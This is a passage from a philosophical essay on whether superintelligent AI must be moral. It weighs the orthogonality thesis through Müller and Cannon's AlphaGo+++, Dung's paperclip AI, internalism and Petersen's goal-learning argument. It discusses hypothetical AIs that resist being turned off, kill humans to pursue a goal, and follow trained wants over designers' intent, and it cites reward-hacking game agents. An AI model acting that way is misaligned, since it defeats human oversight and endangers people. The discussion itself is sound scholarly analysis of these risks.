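Making paperclips does not seem to be a goal of this kind. If a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless people made as many paperclips as they could, people would probably make a great many. They would do it to stay alive, so the example shows that intelligence can serve this goal but doesn't show that a mind could have it for its own sake. But the critic still has to explain why a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could not have the same skills.

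Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. But they argue that people who expect AI to escape human control have in mind a broader ability, general intelligence, which includes stepping back from a task and asking whether it is worth doing. Their example is an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. Defenders of the scenario suppose that the program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". They also suppose that it cannot think that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing a human hurts them and so should be avoided. Müller and Cannon consider it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and rule out the others.

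The stabbing example suggests that the line is less arbitrary than it looks. The thought combines two claims, that stabbing hurts people and that one should therefore avoid it. AlphaGo+++ needs to know the first to deal with people, since people who are hurt fight back or call for help. The second is a judgment about what there is reason to do, and the program could plan just as well without accepting it. The same gap separates the three descriptive parts of the view from practical acceptance. Müller and Cannon's example that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones is stronger, because any planner could find that thought useful.

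Dung (2024) goes further in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* and grants that the AI could also understand the moral claim. A superintelligent AI might give better answers than anyone about what one morally ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, but still want only paperclips. It could reflect on whether to change its goal, but would have no motive to do so, since changing it would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

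Müller and Cannon point out that people revise their goals after reflection and act on the new ones. This doesn't show that every intelligent agent must do so. Dung suggests that an AI's final goal may be more like the human need for food and oxygen, which nobody revises, or that training may fix the goal independently of the AI's reasoning.

### If moral judgments always motivate

Olle Häggström, whose argument Dung discusses, tries to connect understanding to motivation. His argument assumes that there are objective moral truths, that one can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is moved to do it. A superintelligent AI would then presumably know the moral truths and be moved to act on them. The third assumption is a strong form of moral internalism. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of philosophers specialising in the nature of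 morality accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgments motivate only people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational.

Dung grants the strong form of internalism for the sake of argument but denies that it makes us any safer. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. If an AI says killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, the internalist will say it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. The internalist could be right, but the AI would still exist and be just as intelligent.

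The same reply applies to Nagel, who held that motivational content is part of a practical judgment. If an agent is wholly unmoved by what it says about other people's reasons, his followers can say that it is not making practical judgments about them from the impersonal standpoint. But this is only a point about how to describe the agent, and it leaves open whether such a mind could exist and how often training would produce one.

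Dung looks to AI training for an answer to this last question. With reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to become very good at maximising almost any reward they specify. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points in ways their designers never intended, such as moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing the game. Their skill did not make them pursue a more sensible goal. But Dung leaves open whether such a wide variety of rewards could also produce an agent competent at complex tasks throughout the real world.

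According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton argues, partly from evidence about psychopaths' cognitive deficits, that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. A generally intelligent AI would then tend to learn both. The experiment with the dots gives this suggestion only limited support, because the prisoners differed from other people in what they did automatically and not in what they could do when asked. If Railton is right, an AI that wants only paperclips is unlikely but still possible.

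### Learning what one's goal is

Petersen makes the most direct case that a superintelligent AI would come to care about others, and part of it resembles Nagel's. He starts by arguing that even the goal "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. It leaves open whether a staple counts, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or one that nobody can use because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. The designers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the AI will have to learn what its goal is. Petersen thinks it would have to do this by making its goals and beliefs fit together as well as possible, since it has no more basic goal to guide it.

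A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its future selves, or its later actions will undo its earlier ones. Petersen describes Hortense, a character who, like Parfit's man, does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a Tuesday operation without enough anaesthetic, and has to hire thugs to take her there because she knows she will want to cancel when the day comes. An AI's future selves are harder to identify, since engineers can copy a program, split it or merge it with others. In Petersen's view, an AI is connected to its successors by a goal that passes from one to the next.

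Petersen argues that this connection also extends back to the AI's designers. The AI inherited its goal from them, so to understand the goal it must consider why they wanted paperclips, and it will discover that they wanted something to hold paper together. The designers' goals are in turn connected with other people's, with no sharp boundaries between them. An AI that tried to make sense of its own goal would therefore end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is very close to ethical reasoning. He cites Nagel and Parfit, who both tried to extend people's concern for their own future to other people.

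This part of the argument has the same weakness as Nagel's when applied to the paperclip AI. People care about their future selves, so an argument that no sharp boundary separates them from others might lead them to care about others too. The AI cares about its future self only as a producer of paperclips. If the boundary disappeared, it would work just as willingly with any other producer, but it would have no new reason to care about the manager in Leeds.

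Petersen's point about vague goals is stronger. If the AI's goal is to do whatever its designers meant, then what people want matters to it from the start, and it has to understand people to find out what that is. An intelligent agent could arrive at something like altruism this way, but it would do so because of its goal, not because it saw itself as one agent among many. An AI could also learn exactly what its designers had meant and still pursue what its training had made it want.

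Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent AIs will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He also admits that his argument might not apply to an AI with a simple goal it doesn't have to learn. If engineers could specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, an AI might become superintelligent with the sole goal of producing more objects that met the specification.
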